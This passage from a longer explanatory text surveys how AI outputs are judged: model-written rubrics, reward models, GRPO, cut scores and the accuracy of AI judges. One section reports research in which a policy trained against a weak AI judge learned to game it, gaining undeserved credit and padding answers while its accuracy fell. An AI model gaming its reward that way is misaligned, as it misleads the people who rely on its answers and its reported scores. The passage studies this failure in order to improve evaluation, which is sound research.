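In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested how closely model-written criteria match human ones. Their method, GER-Eval, separates writing the criteria from applying them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote roughly five to eight criteria for each of four tasks: open-ended dialogue, replies to users' instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Depending on the model and the prompt, 67 to 100 percent of a model's distinct criteria matched a human criterion for replies to instructions, and 20 to 80 percent did for news summaries.

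Siro and colleagues then had all the models score texts with the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. On dialogue, the models' scores under Llama's criteria agreed well, at 0.73 to 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. On biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 for every criterion on either model's list. Both lists included "accuracy", but the models evidently applied it differently. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

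These matching percentages measure what share of the model's criteria are on the human list, so a model that wrote only one criterion would score 100 percent if that criterion was on the list. To find out what a model left out, researchers have to measure how much of the human list it covered.

Karkehabadi and colleagues did this for legal due diligence, the checking of documents before a merger or a large contract. Senior practitioners had written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each test task. One criterion required the summary to give the contract's total value of $43.2 million. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric in a single attempt, it covered 78 percent of the human criteria on average. Karkehabadi and colleagues then had the same model search the documents in several ways, such as going clause by clause or following a name from one document to the next. Coverage rose to 87 percent. Each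 new way of searching added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5.

The search produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, too many for a practical rubric, so the system ranked them without access to the human list. Its top 60 covered only 35 percent of the human criteria. A selector with access to the human list covered 88 percent with 60 criteria, as much as the full set of candidates covered. Karkehabadi and colleagues call the difference, about 53 points, the coverage-selection gap.

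The ranking formula explains much of the gap. It scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbors, so requirements that the model had proposed in many wordings ranked high, and a rare but important one could rank low. When a language model pruned the candidates instead, it removed useful criteria. The gap also looks large because the comparison is with a selector that had the answer key. A lawyer choosing 60 criteria would probably fall somewhere between the two. There were only four test tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also decided which ones matched. The result is still a reason for caution when a model writes a short rubric, because the rubric can omit a requirement that the model proposed.

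### What happens when a policy trains on an incomplete rubric

A missing criterion may do little harm in a single evaluation, but in training the policy has thousands of chances to learn which faults go unpenalized. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric for that prompt from RubricHub, and the reward was the share of available points it earned. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much stronger models that took no part in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers afterward.

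This design separates two ways for the reward to go wrong. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 training steps what share of the criteria newly credited to the policy were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share of undeserved credit rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Typically the judge accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted the right topic without the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was similar.

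Results on HealthBench differed in a similar way. The medical policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.32.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap narrowed while the panel's marks were improving, and it stalled or widened once the policy was mostly fooling the weak judge. The correlation with the panel's marks was between 0.91 and 0.97. But because the measure uses answers written to the rubric as its target, it presumably can't detect what the rubric omits.

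The strong judge reduced that second problem but didn't solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost ground:

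| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more factual claims and more false ones. Training with the weak judge roughly doubled the decline in overall quality. The decline was smaller in science, but the policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric.

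Mahmoud and colleagues blame the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6 percent went to correctness or to leaving things out. During training, the policy's success on the first group rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its success on the second fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. They reason that people can list what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or sound overconfident.

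This explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence is only correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. The obvious test would be to add penalties to the same rubrics and train again, which they leave for later work. They also ran each configuration only once.

HealthBench offers some support. Its physicians put 22.5 percent of the weight on errors and things to avoid, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive among the non-hormonal ones. When the panel compared the same two models on HealthBench questions, its verdicts with and without the rubric agreed in 58.5 percent of the cases that weren't ties, compared with 27.8 percent for the RubricHub rubrics. The questions also differed, so the penalties may not fully explain the higher agreement.

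### Side effects and a second assessor

Mahmoud and colleagues don't draw on program evaluation, so the parallel with it is an inference. The rubric corresponds to a program's stated goals, and the trained policy met more of them. The longer, less accurate answers resemble a program's side effects, and an evaluator who checked only the rubric would have missed most of them. The AI case is worse because the measurement itself probably caused the side effects, whereas a program's side effects may be unrelated to how its success is measured. Training rewarded the policy for each additional rubric item and penalized the accompanying errors only slightly.

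Goal-free evaluation suggests a remedy, which is to have someone assess the trained policy without seeing the rubric. This assessor would read questions and answers and note any effects, good or bad, that the answers might have on the person who asked. A colleague would withhold the rubric, as the instructor withheld the goals at the summer camp. Developers would still use the rubric. In the 12 goal-free evaluations that Youker's *What, How, and Why?* (2019) examines, the evaluators likewise treated the method as a supplement to goal-based evaluation, and they used it partly to find side effects. Developers could then turn the faults the assessor finds into penalties for the next round of training.

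The panel that judged without the rubrics came close to being such an assessor, but it still had criteria. Its prompt listed the five qualities in the table, described levels of performance for each, and included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. A developer who wanted exhaustive answers could have written a different prompt and might have got a different winner. Most people would worry about the fall in factual correctness in medical advice, but how much the fall in conciseness matters depends on how much the reader values brevity. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's item-by-item marking against human experts, but no doctors compared the two models' answers as a whole.

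Removing the five qualities from the prompt would only leave the judges using unstated criteria, as King's shoe buyer does. A human assessor would have the same problem, and someone new to a program can miss something basic. After watching people at the camp learn to feed and move campers with disabilities, the goal-free team drew up six criteria, but these didn't include safety, which was first on the other team's list.

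## Standards: the difference between better and good enough

Even a complete list of criteria doesn't settle how well an answer has to do on each one. Suppose a language model writes four answers to the daughter's question, and all four say her father should wait until Monday. One adds that he should call an ambulance if the symptoms return. That answer is the best of the four, but it could still leave him at home when he needs emergency care.

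### Ranking and grading

Scriven separates choosing the best item in a set from deciding whether it is good enough. Ranking puts items in order, and a rank has no meaning outside the set. Depending on what else is in the set, an item may rank first with negligible merit or last despite being superb. Grading puts each item in a category such as "excellent" or "unacceptable". The categories must cover every likely case, and everything in a higher category must be better than everything in a lower one. Their names must also keep their ordinary meaning, so that work graded "unacceptable" really is unacceptable.

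Grading and ranking can't substitute for each other. If twenty candidates for one scholarship all have an A, the committee still has to rank them. If it only ranks them, it may give the scholarship to someone who isn't qualified. A ranking can also change when a new candidate is added. A fifth answer to the daughter's question, for example, could move the current best answer to second place without changing its grade, which depends only on the answer and the standard.

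Grading on the curve breaks the rule about names, because a teacher who fails the bottom tenth of every class uses a word for inadequate work to describe a rank. Scriven calls this self-contradictory and ethically abhorrent, since some students who fail may have done acceptable work. Defenders of the curve say it avoids the errors of subjective judgment in large classes. Scriven replies that it is valid only if classes don't vary, every test is equally hard and nobody leaks the questions. Even then, someone still judges quality when deciding how many points each question is worth.

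### What a Bradley-Terry score leaves open

A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula only ranks. Since only the gaps between scores matter, adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and the number can even differ between prompts. Let r(x, A) be the score of answer A to prompt x, and add to every score a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The new gap between A and B is

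[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The added number cancels out. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the formula gives A an 88 percent chance of being preferred. It gives the same chance for scores of 12 and 10, or −8 and −10. A developer could add 10 to every score for the stroke question and subtract 8 from every score for a birthday message without changing any predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that such a model is a proxy learned from comparisons and can't serve as an absolute measuring device.

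Fitting the reward model therefore doesn't set a threshold for acceptable answers. A score of zero has no special meaning, and neither does a high score. The training data don't set a threshold either, because they record only which answer the annotator chose, even when both were dangerous or both were excellent.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives slightly more than an order, because the difference between two scores is a gap like those in what Scriven calls gap-ranking, as when a horse wins by three lengths. But this gap reflects how reliably annotators would pick the winner, which can differ from how much better the winner is. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone may prefer the correct one, though it is hardly better.

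A real reward model scores all prompts with one network, so its scores may track quality across prompts. A developer can test for this, but training doesn't guarantee it. For uses that need a reliable level of confidence, such as blocking unsafe answers, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. That step needs examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, which comparisons alone don't provide.

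Some reward models learn from ratings instead. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, describes models that predict the rating an answer would get on a 5- or 10-point scale. The scale is fixed, because adding 10 to every score would make the predictions wrong. But a score of 4 from one of these models, like a 4 from an AI judge, is a grade only if someone has defined what an answer must do to earn it.

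### Relative rewards in training

Some training methods make rewards relative even when the scores are tied to a standard. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward. GRPO then computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

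Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the reward is the share of rubric points an answer earns, and the developer considers 0.7 good enough. Four answers earn 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30. The mean is 0.3025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, so the best answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The advantages would be the same if the four had earned 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, or if one had earned full marks and the other three nothing. Subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between them.

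Other methods still subtract a mean reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains a model either to answer a question or to abstain, with a reward that depends on a threshold requested in the prompt. But it still compares each response with others to the same question, by subtracting the mean reward of the others in its group.

A pass/fail reward keeps part of the standard when each answer's advantage is measured against the group's mean reward. In a group with both passes and failures, every pass gets a positive advantage and every failure a negative one. But if all the answers fail, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, just as if they had all passed.

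Scriven's objection to grading on the curve doesn't apply to GRPO, which uses scores to choose which of the policy's answers to make more likely. Scriven assigns this kind of choice to ranking, not grading. The probabilities of all the possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training can't make every answer more likely at once. Subtracting the mean score reduces the noise in training without changing which answers do best. Even reinforcing the least bad of four bad answers may be a step toward good ones.

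This reply seems right about the subtraction. It is a weaker defense of dividing by the standard deviation, because how strongly to reinforce an answer depends on how much better it is. It isn't obvious that an answer that earns an extra hundredth of the points should be reinforced as strongly as the only good answer in its group.

The reply also applies only to the options that were sampled. A policy can learn to decline a question it can't answer well only if declining is one of the options and the reward ranks it above a bad attempt. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes responses that decline in the preference data, and ranks them above any attempt when the documents supplied with a legal question can't support an answer. The reward model still learns from comparisons, but someone first had to decide which documents were good enough to answer from.

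### Decisions that need a grade

Developers and their systems also make decisions that can't be settled by a ranking. Before releasing a model that gives medical advice, a developer needs to know whether the advice is safe enough, and beating last year's model doesn't show that it is. A chatbot that can refuse needs a quality threshold below which refusing is better than answering. A health service that passes hard cases to a nurse needs a similar threshold for handing them over. A system that keeps writing answers until it has a good one needs a standard for when to stop.

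*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the last case as a choice between accepting an answer and generating another. The right choice depends on the probability that the answer is acceptable.

How likely an answer must be to be acceptable before it is worth showing also depends on the stakes. Suppose a bad answer to the stroke question does nine times as much harm as an acceptable one does good, and withholding the answer does neither. If q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, showing it is worthwhile when q > 9 × (1 − q), or q > 0.9. For a birthday message, where a bad answer might do only as much harm as a good one does good, q needs to be above 0.5. A Bradley-Terry score doesn't provide q in either case.

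### Reward models that learn where acceptable begins

A small change to the comparisons can supply the missing reference point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let annotators reject all the answers on offer. They call this the outside option, a term from economists' models of how people choose. Rejection always has a score of zero. With two answers on offer, the probability that an annotator picks A is

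P(A) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) and R(B) are the scores and the 1 stands for rejection, since e^0 = 1. Adding a constant to both scores now changes the prediction:

| Scores of A and B | Picks A | Picks B | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0005% |
| 2 and 0 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| −2 and −4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% |

In every row, the annotators who pick an answer choose A 88 percent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the three rows alike. With the outside option, a score above zero means an annotator is more likely to accept the answer than to reject it. Annotators can be stricter about a factual question than about a poem, and the model learns each score relative to the standard they apply to that kind of prompt.

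Rho and Lee tested the method by having a very small language model, with 270 million parameters, continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A program that rates sentiment stood in for the annotators, and a continuation counted as acceptable if the program rated it more positive than negative.

When the language model wrote one continuation per prompt, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable ones. When the language model wrote 32 per prompt and the highest-scoring one was kept, that number rose to 210, even though average quality improved. Some prompts rarely led to an acceptable continuation, and generating more bad ones raised the chance that the reward model would overrate one.

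Rho and Lee then raised the threshold as the number of continuations grew, from 0.26 for four to about 0.75 for 32, and checked for an acceptable one after each batch of 16. Wrong acceptances fell to 63, but the system accepted only 65.7 percent of the acceptable continuations, down from 95.4 percent. They also tried a threshold of zero, which let the system stop as soon as a batch contained a continuation that seemed acceptable. The average time fell from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but the system made 225 wrong acceptances. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does.

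The experiment shows that the method can work when acceptability has a simple definition and the annotators are simulated. Real annotators may be much less consistent about what they reject. The zero point also marks only what annotators will accept. If they accept the Monday answer, it will score above zero, and the developer still needs a reason to trust their judgment about strokes.

Some annotators have already had such an option. Rho and Lee point out that those who labeled the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both answers as invalid, but its developers used the mark only to remove those examples before training.

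*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds grades to the training data. Its reward model estimates the probability that an answer's score is each whole number from 1 to 9. Answers labeled "bad" should score 1 to 3, "normal" 4 to 6, and "good" 7 to 9. Training shifts the probabilities toward the labeled range and ranks preferred answers above rejected ones.

The labels made the scores more informative. Experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. Without the labels, the model mostly scored the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5, probably because the original language model already associated high numbers with quality. With the labels, the scores moved to between 7 and 9 for good answers and between 1 and 3 for bad ones. The average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 26.7 percent for the original language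 model to 10.6 percent after training on preferences, and to 5.2 percent with the labels.

Ranking didn't always benefit. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a test with verifiable answers, but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the labels, most of which were generated by an AI system and lightly corrected by people. With more careful human labels for role-playing conversations, results improved throughout. Even then, the reward model's top choice among five to ten replies was a good one, according to the human labels, for only 55.8 percent of questions. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same material reached 51.2 percent.

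### How examiners set a standard

These methods move the problem to the people who supply the labels, who have to be told what "good" means. Examiners have long had to explain this to the people who mark exams. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the evidence on how people and AI judges grade written answers in law. In one German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another study, a marking scheme reduced the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94.

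Evaluators can set a standard by describing each level of performance. For the stroke question, an excellent answer might send the father to an emergency department today, explain why, and tell the daughter how to get him there safely. An acceptable answer might send him there today without the explanation or instructions, and an unacceptable one would allow waiting until Monday. Fewer levels make agreement easier, and Nagl finds that experts agree best on yes-or-no criteria. But he warns that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information.

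Graders can still disagree about what a description means, such as what counts as "explaining why". Examiners therefore also use anchor examples, which are real answers with agreed grades. A borderline answer can show where "acceptable" ends more precisely than further description. According to Nagl, rubrics improve agreement most when they are specific to the task and come with examples or training for the graders.

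Organizers of important exams also calibrate the examiners, who all practice on the same set of completed exams before grading begins. During grading, the organizers can slip in exams with known marks to catch anyone who has become stricter or more lenient. Two people may also grade each exam independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements, as on the new American bar exam.

A cut score turns points into grades. Nagl argues that the examiner has to choose it, because deciding how many points are enough to pass is part of evaluating the work. A computer program should then apply it, since language models make mistakes when adding up points. Adjusting the cut score to match human grades changes the standard, unlike improving how a judge applies a criterion, so Nagl wants an examiner to approve the adjustment.

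Under German law, examiners must apply the same standard to everyone who takes an exam, but they may not fix the passing level rigidly without regard to average results. An unusually low average can be evidence that the exam was too hard. Using that evidence to adjust the passing level is different from grading on a curve, where examiners decide beforehand that, for example, a tenth of the candidates will fail. Scriven also objects to fixed rules that give an A for any mark above 85 percent, because 86 percent on an easy test may be worth only a B.

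Some AI researchers have begun to derive cut scores from evidence. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical language models, asked hospital physicians to answer 285 of its cases. Other physicians scored the answers against a rubric for each case, and the average score, rounded to 10, became the threshold for the models. This follows established methods for exams, such as comparing the scores of people known to be competent with those of people who aren't, or finding the typical score of borderline candidates. It ties the threshold to real doctors' work, but an average is a demanding minimum, since many of the physicians' own answers probably fell below it. *ClinConsensus* also warns that the threshold doesn't mark what is clinically safe.

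By contrast, *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) counts an answer as a pass if an AI judge gives it at least 6 out of 10 on every dimension. Human annotators using the same rubric and pass mark agreed with the judge on 98 percent of answers in one test and 96 percent in another. This shows that people and the judge can apply the pass mark consistently, but not that 6 is the right pass mark.

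### Anchors and cut scores for AI judges

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested whether anchor examples help AI judges. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 sets of short physics essays out of 100. They did so with no guidance, then with the guidance that the human markers had used, and finally with the guidance and five marked sets that ranged from weak to strong. The table gives the models' average mark, and how closely the mean of their marks followed the average of five human markers:

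| | Average mark | Average error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Guidance | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and anchors | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The human average was 66.3, so written guidance barely helped, while the anchors brought the marks close to the human level. The anchors did not improve the models' ranking of the sets, which was no better than chance. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05 between them, so the models had little to match. A marker who gave every set 66 without reading it would probably have had an error about as low as that of the anchored models. The models learned from the anchors which marks were usual, but there is no evidence that they also learned what makes a set deserve a particular mark.

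A faulty standard can also make marks far less accurate while leaving most of the ranking intact. Yeadon and colleagues had the same models mark answers to school and textbook physics questions, and in one condition supplied a false solution. The average error rose from 12.7 percent of the available marks to 31.6 percent, because the models penalized correct answers that didn't match the false solution. Yet the rank correlation with the human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. Nagl observes that a judge can correlate perfectly with human graders while making every grade three points too high, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect who passes.

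The choice of scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range changed. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0-to-5 scale and lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, though the best scale varied between tasks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports modest gains from using a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, but no consistent further gain from seven points. It also reports that more detailed instructions produced steadier scores. Converting a pass mark of 3 out of 5 to 6 out of 10 may therefore change which answers pass.

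*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows the effect of such shifts at a cut score, using essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with a pass mark of 600 points. Measured against the reference marks, the harshest of the inexpensive AI judges wrongly failed 56 percent of all the essays. Correcting its marks by a constant amount, estimated from 100 anchor essays, reduced wrong failures to 10 percent but left wrong passes at 16 percent. The correction couldn't fix the judge's ranking errors because shifting every mark equally keeps the essays in the same order. The paper concludes that none of the judges it tested should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

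A rubric doesn't remove the problem. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam. The AI judge gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for errors so fundamental that good work elsewhere couldn't make up for them.

Nagl's remedy is to have the judge propose grades and an examiner decide. The judge would flag exams close to the pass mark and answers that take an approach the rubric doesn't cover, even when it was confident in its grade. Such a system may save less work than its designers hope. On one calculus exam, matching human accuracy required sending about 70 percent of the items to people.

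## Checking an answer against the criteria and justifying the verdict

Once a judge has a criterion and a standard, it still has to decide whether the answer meets them, and it can get this wrong even when the criterion is simple. Suppose the criterion is "tells him to go to an emergency department today", and an answer to the daughter's question says that if the symptoms return, she should take him to an emergency department at once. The right verdict is "not met", because the advice depends on something that hasn't happened. A judge that only looks for a mention of an emergency department would mark the criterion as met.

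Different criteria also need different evidence. A single sentence from an answer can show that it advises the father to go to hospital. The judge has to read the whole answer to establish that it doesn't warn him against driving. To check the answer's claims about strokes, the judge needs medical facts from outside it.

Some simple arithmetic shows how mistakes enter the score. Suppose the score is the share of criteria that the judge marks as met, and the true share is p. The judge misses a criterion that the answer meets with probability m, and gives credit for one that it doesn't meet with probability f. Then

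average score = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

If m is 0.1 and f is 0.3, an answer that meets 80 percent of the criteria scores 0.78 on average, and one that meets 20 percent scores 0.42. The good answer's score is nearly right, but the bad answer's score has more than doubled, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.36. A longer rubric reduces the effect of random mistakes, which partly cancel out, but not the effect of leniency, which pushes every item in the same direction. The error rates can also change during training as the policy learns. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, for example, gave more and more undeserved credit.

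### How accurately judges apply single criteria

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured these mistakes on 5,003 text-criterion pairs that people had already judged. The pairs come from nine panels drawn from seven public benchmarks. On two panels the judge decides whether a text meets a criterion, and on the other seven it mostly rates the text on an ordered scale. Every judge received the same wording of the criteria and no examples.

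Three of the judges were AI judges from their makers' cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, a newer type that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The AI judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much to run as the decision models.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that exactly matched the human label. Where several people had rated each text, the last column shows how often a single rater matched the average of the others.

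| Panel | Three AI judges | Jev | Decider | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (met or not) | 76–79 | 81 | 80 | – |
| Health replies (met or not) | 70–80 | 77 | 75 | – |
| Language learners' essays | 14–30 | 13 | 47 | 51 |
| Chatbot turns | 58–61 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 47–57 | 49 | 41 | 65 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 39–55 | 49 | 63 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 65–72 | 69 | 70 | 55 |
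| Replies about a topic | 59–66 | 62 | 61 | 62 |
| Replies in a given persona | 58–61 | 56 | 58 | 73 |

The judges were wrong on about a fifth to a third of the simple yes-or-no criteria. Some of the results for graded criteria are less impressive when compared with simple rules. On the long answers, every judge beat the individual human raters, but none did significantly better than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. That rule was right 68 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, a rule that didn't use the reply at all scored 60 percent, which beat Jev and all three AI judges. The Decider did better than the rule, but its training data included HelpSteer2 ratings.

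Many of the mistaken ratings were harsher than people's. Rao and Callison-Burch define a judge's offset as the average level it gives minus the average level people gave. Jev and all three AI judges had a negative offset on six of the seven graded panels. The difference was largest for the essays, where human raters put 36 percent of the ratings in the top two of five levels, while neither Jev nor any AI judge put more than about 4 percent there.

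Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. This would fit Yeadon and colleagues' finding that example essays corrected the level of AI marks when written guidance didn't. But Rao and Callison-Burch proposed this explanation after seeing the errors, and it doesn't fit the results from the Decider, which used the same wording and came much closer to the human essay ratings.

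The size of an offset can also depend on how the researchers computed the human label. Almost half of the essay labels fell exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's offset was −0.46 levels when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, and almost zero when they rounded them down.

A second judge would catch fewer of these mistakes than one might hope. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the AI judges had ruled on the pairs behind Jev's 12 most confident errors on each graded panel. The judges had given the same wrong verdict in 96 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent if their mistakes had been independent. For the Decider's errors, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Sending Jev's least certain cases to an AI judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with a cutoff chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable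 verdicts, because the human raters had disagreed about most of the pairs that Jev got confidently wrong.

These findings held when the AI judges reasoned for longer, when more expensive models replaced them, and when the judges read a whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time. Splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't reliably help either. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having a model mark essays, biology answers and attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Giving the model one complete rubric worked best, and breaking the rubric into a tree of separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

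### When a score has a name

Some reward models give an answer a separate score for each of several named qualities. ArmoRM, for example, produces 19 scores, with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and then combines them. The names show only what the developers meant the scores to measure, so the scores may not be the criterion-by-criterion report that an evaluator would want, even though they look like one.

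One small audit of ArmoRM compared its scores with human judgments on 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. The helpfulness score was higher for the preferred answer only 43 percent of the time. Annotators had chosen some of those answers for being harmless, so this doesn't show that the score is mislabeled. The verbosity score was higher for the preferred answer 39 percent of the time, as one would expect if it measured wordiness correctly and annotators disliked wordy answers.

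HelpSteer2 allows a better test, because people rated five qualities of each answer separately. The audit selected pairs in which the answers differed clearly on one quality and little on the other four. The verbosity score was higher for the wordier answer in 95 percent of 200 pairs, so it does track verbosity. The helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer in only 67 percent of 200 pairs.

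Across 1,600 answers, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so they gave almost the same information. The human ratings may partly explain this, because people's ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2 also have a correlation of 0.94, according to Rao and Callison-Burch. A reward model could predict such ratings perfectly, and its scores still wouldn't show that an answer is helpful in every way except for one factual error. The audit covers only one model, and a few of its comparisons use fewer than a hundred pairs, but developers could run the same test on any reward model with named scores.

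### Requiring evidence for each score

When a judge has to point to the passage behind each verdict, other people can check its reasoning against the text. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS around this idea. A language model first turns a human rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about what evidence each item needs. RULERS then locks the checklist and applies the same one to every text in the task.

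In RULERS, the judge gives each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites the sentences or paragraphs that support its decision. A program checks the citations against the text where it can. RULERS scores a quality such as organization by adding up the points for the relevant items and dividing by the maximum. Three items with 2, 1 and 0 points would give 3 out of 6, or 0.5. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts these results into marks on the human scale.

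Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with four older models, two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, counting large disagreements more than small ones. On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.44 when it just read the rubric and gave a mark, and 0.71 with RULERS. RULERS had the best result in most other tests too, but on summaries a simpler checklist method beat it with both Llama models.

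The conversion to the human scale explains only part of the gain. When GPT-4o-mini marked essays directly, the same kind of conversion raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.54, while the full system reached 0.71. RULERS was fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reworded the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria.

It is less clear how much the evidence requirement contributed to accuracy. Without it, agreement fell on all four kinds of text (from 0.71 to 0.68 on essays, for example). Each drop was small relative to its statistical uncertainty, but their shared direction is weak evidence that the requirement helped.

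The requirement still helps catch some mistakes. If a judge cites a sentence that isn't in the answer, a program can reject the citation. But a real quotation may not support the verdict. For the criterion "tells him to go to an emergency department today", a judge could accurately quote the answer's advice to go there if the symptoms return. Someone still has to decide whether that sentence justifies marking the criterion as met.

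### What makes evidence a good reason

Evaluators call the missing link a warrant. Nunns, Peace and Witten (2015), in *Evaluative reasoning in public-sector evaluation in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe it as the "because" part of an argument, a principle that entitles someone to move from the evidence to the conclusion. The idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account of arguments Fournier applied to evaluation. Arens (2006), in *L’étude du raisonnement dans les pratiques évaluatives*, sets out the parts, which for the short answer about the stroke might be:

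- Claim: the answer gets the urgency right.
- Evidence: it tells the father to go to an emergency department today.
- Warrant: symptoms like his can come shortly before a stroke, so he needs to see a doctor the same day.
- Backing, in case someone doubts the warrant: clinical guidelines on such symptoms.
- Qualifier: this holds unless a doctor is already treating him for them.

Writing out the warrant makes a weak argument easier to spot. A judge might praise the long answer because it covers blood pressure and sleep. The evidence is accurate, but the warrant would have to be that covering more topics makes an answer to an urgent medical question better, and few people would accept that.

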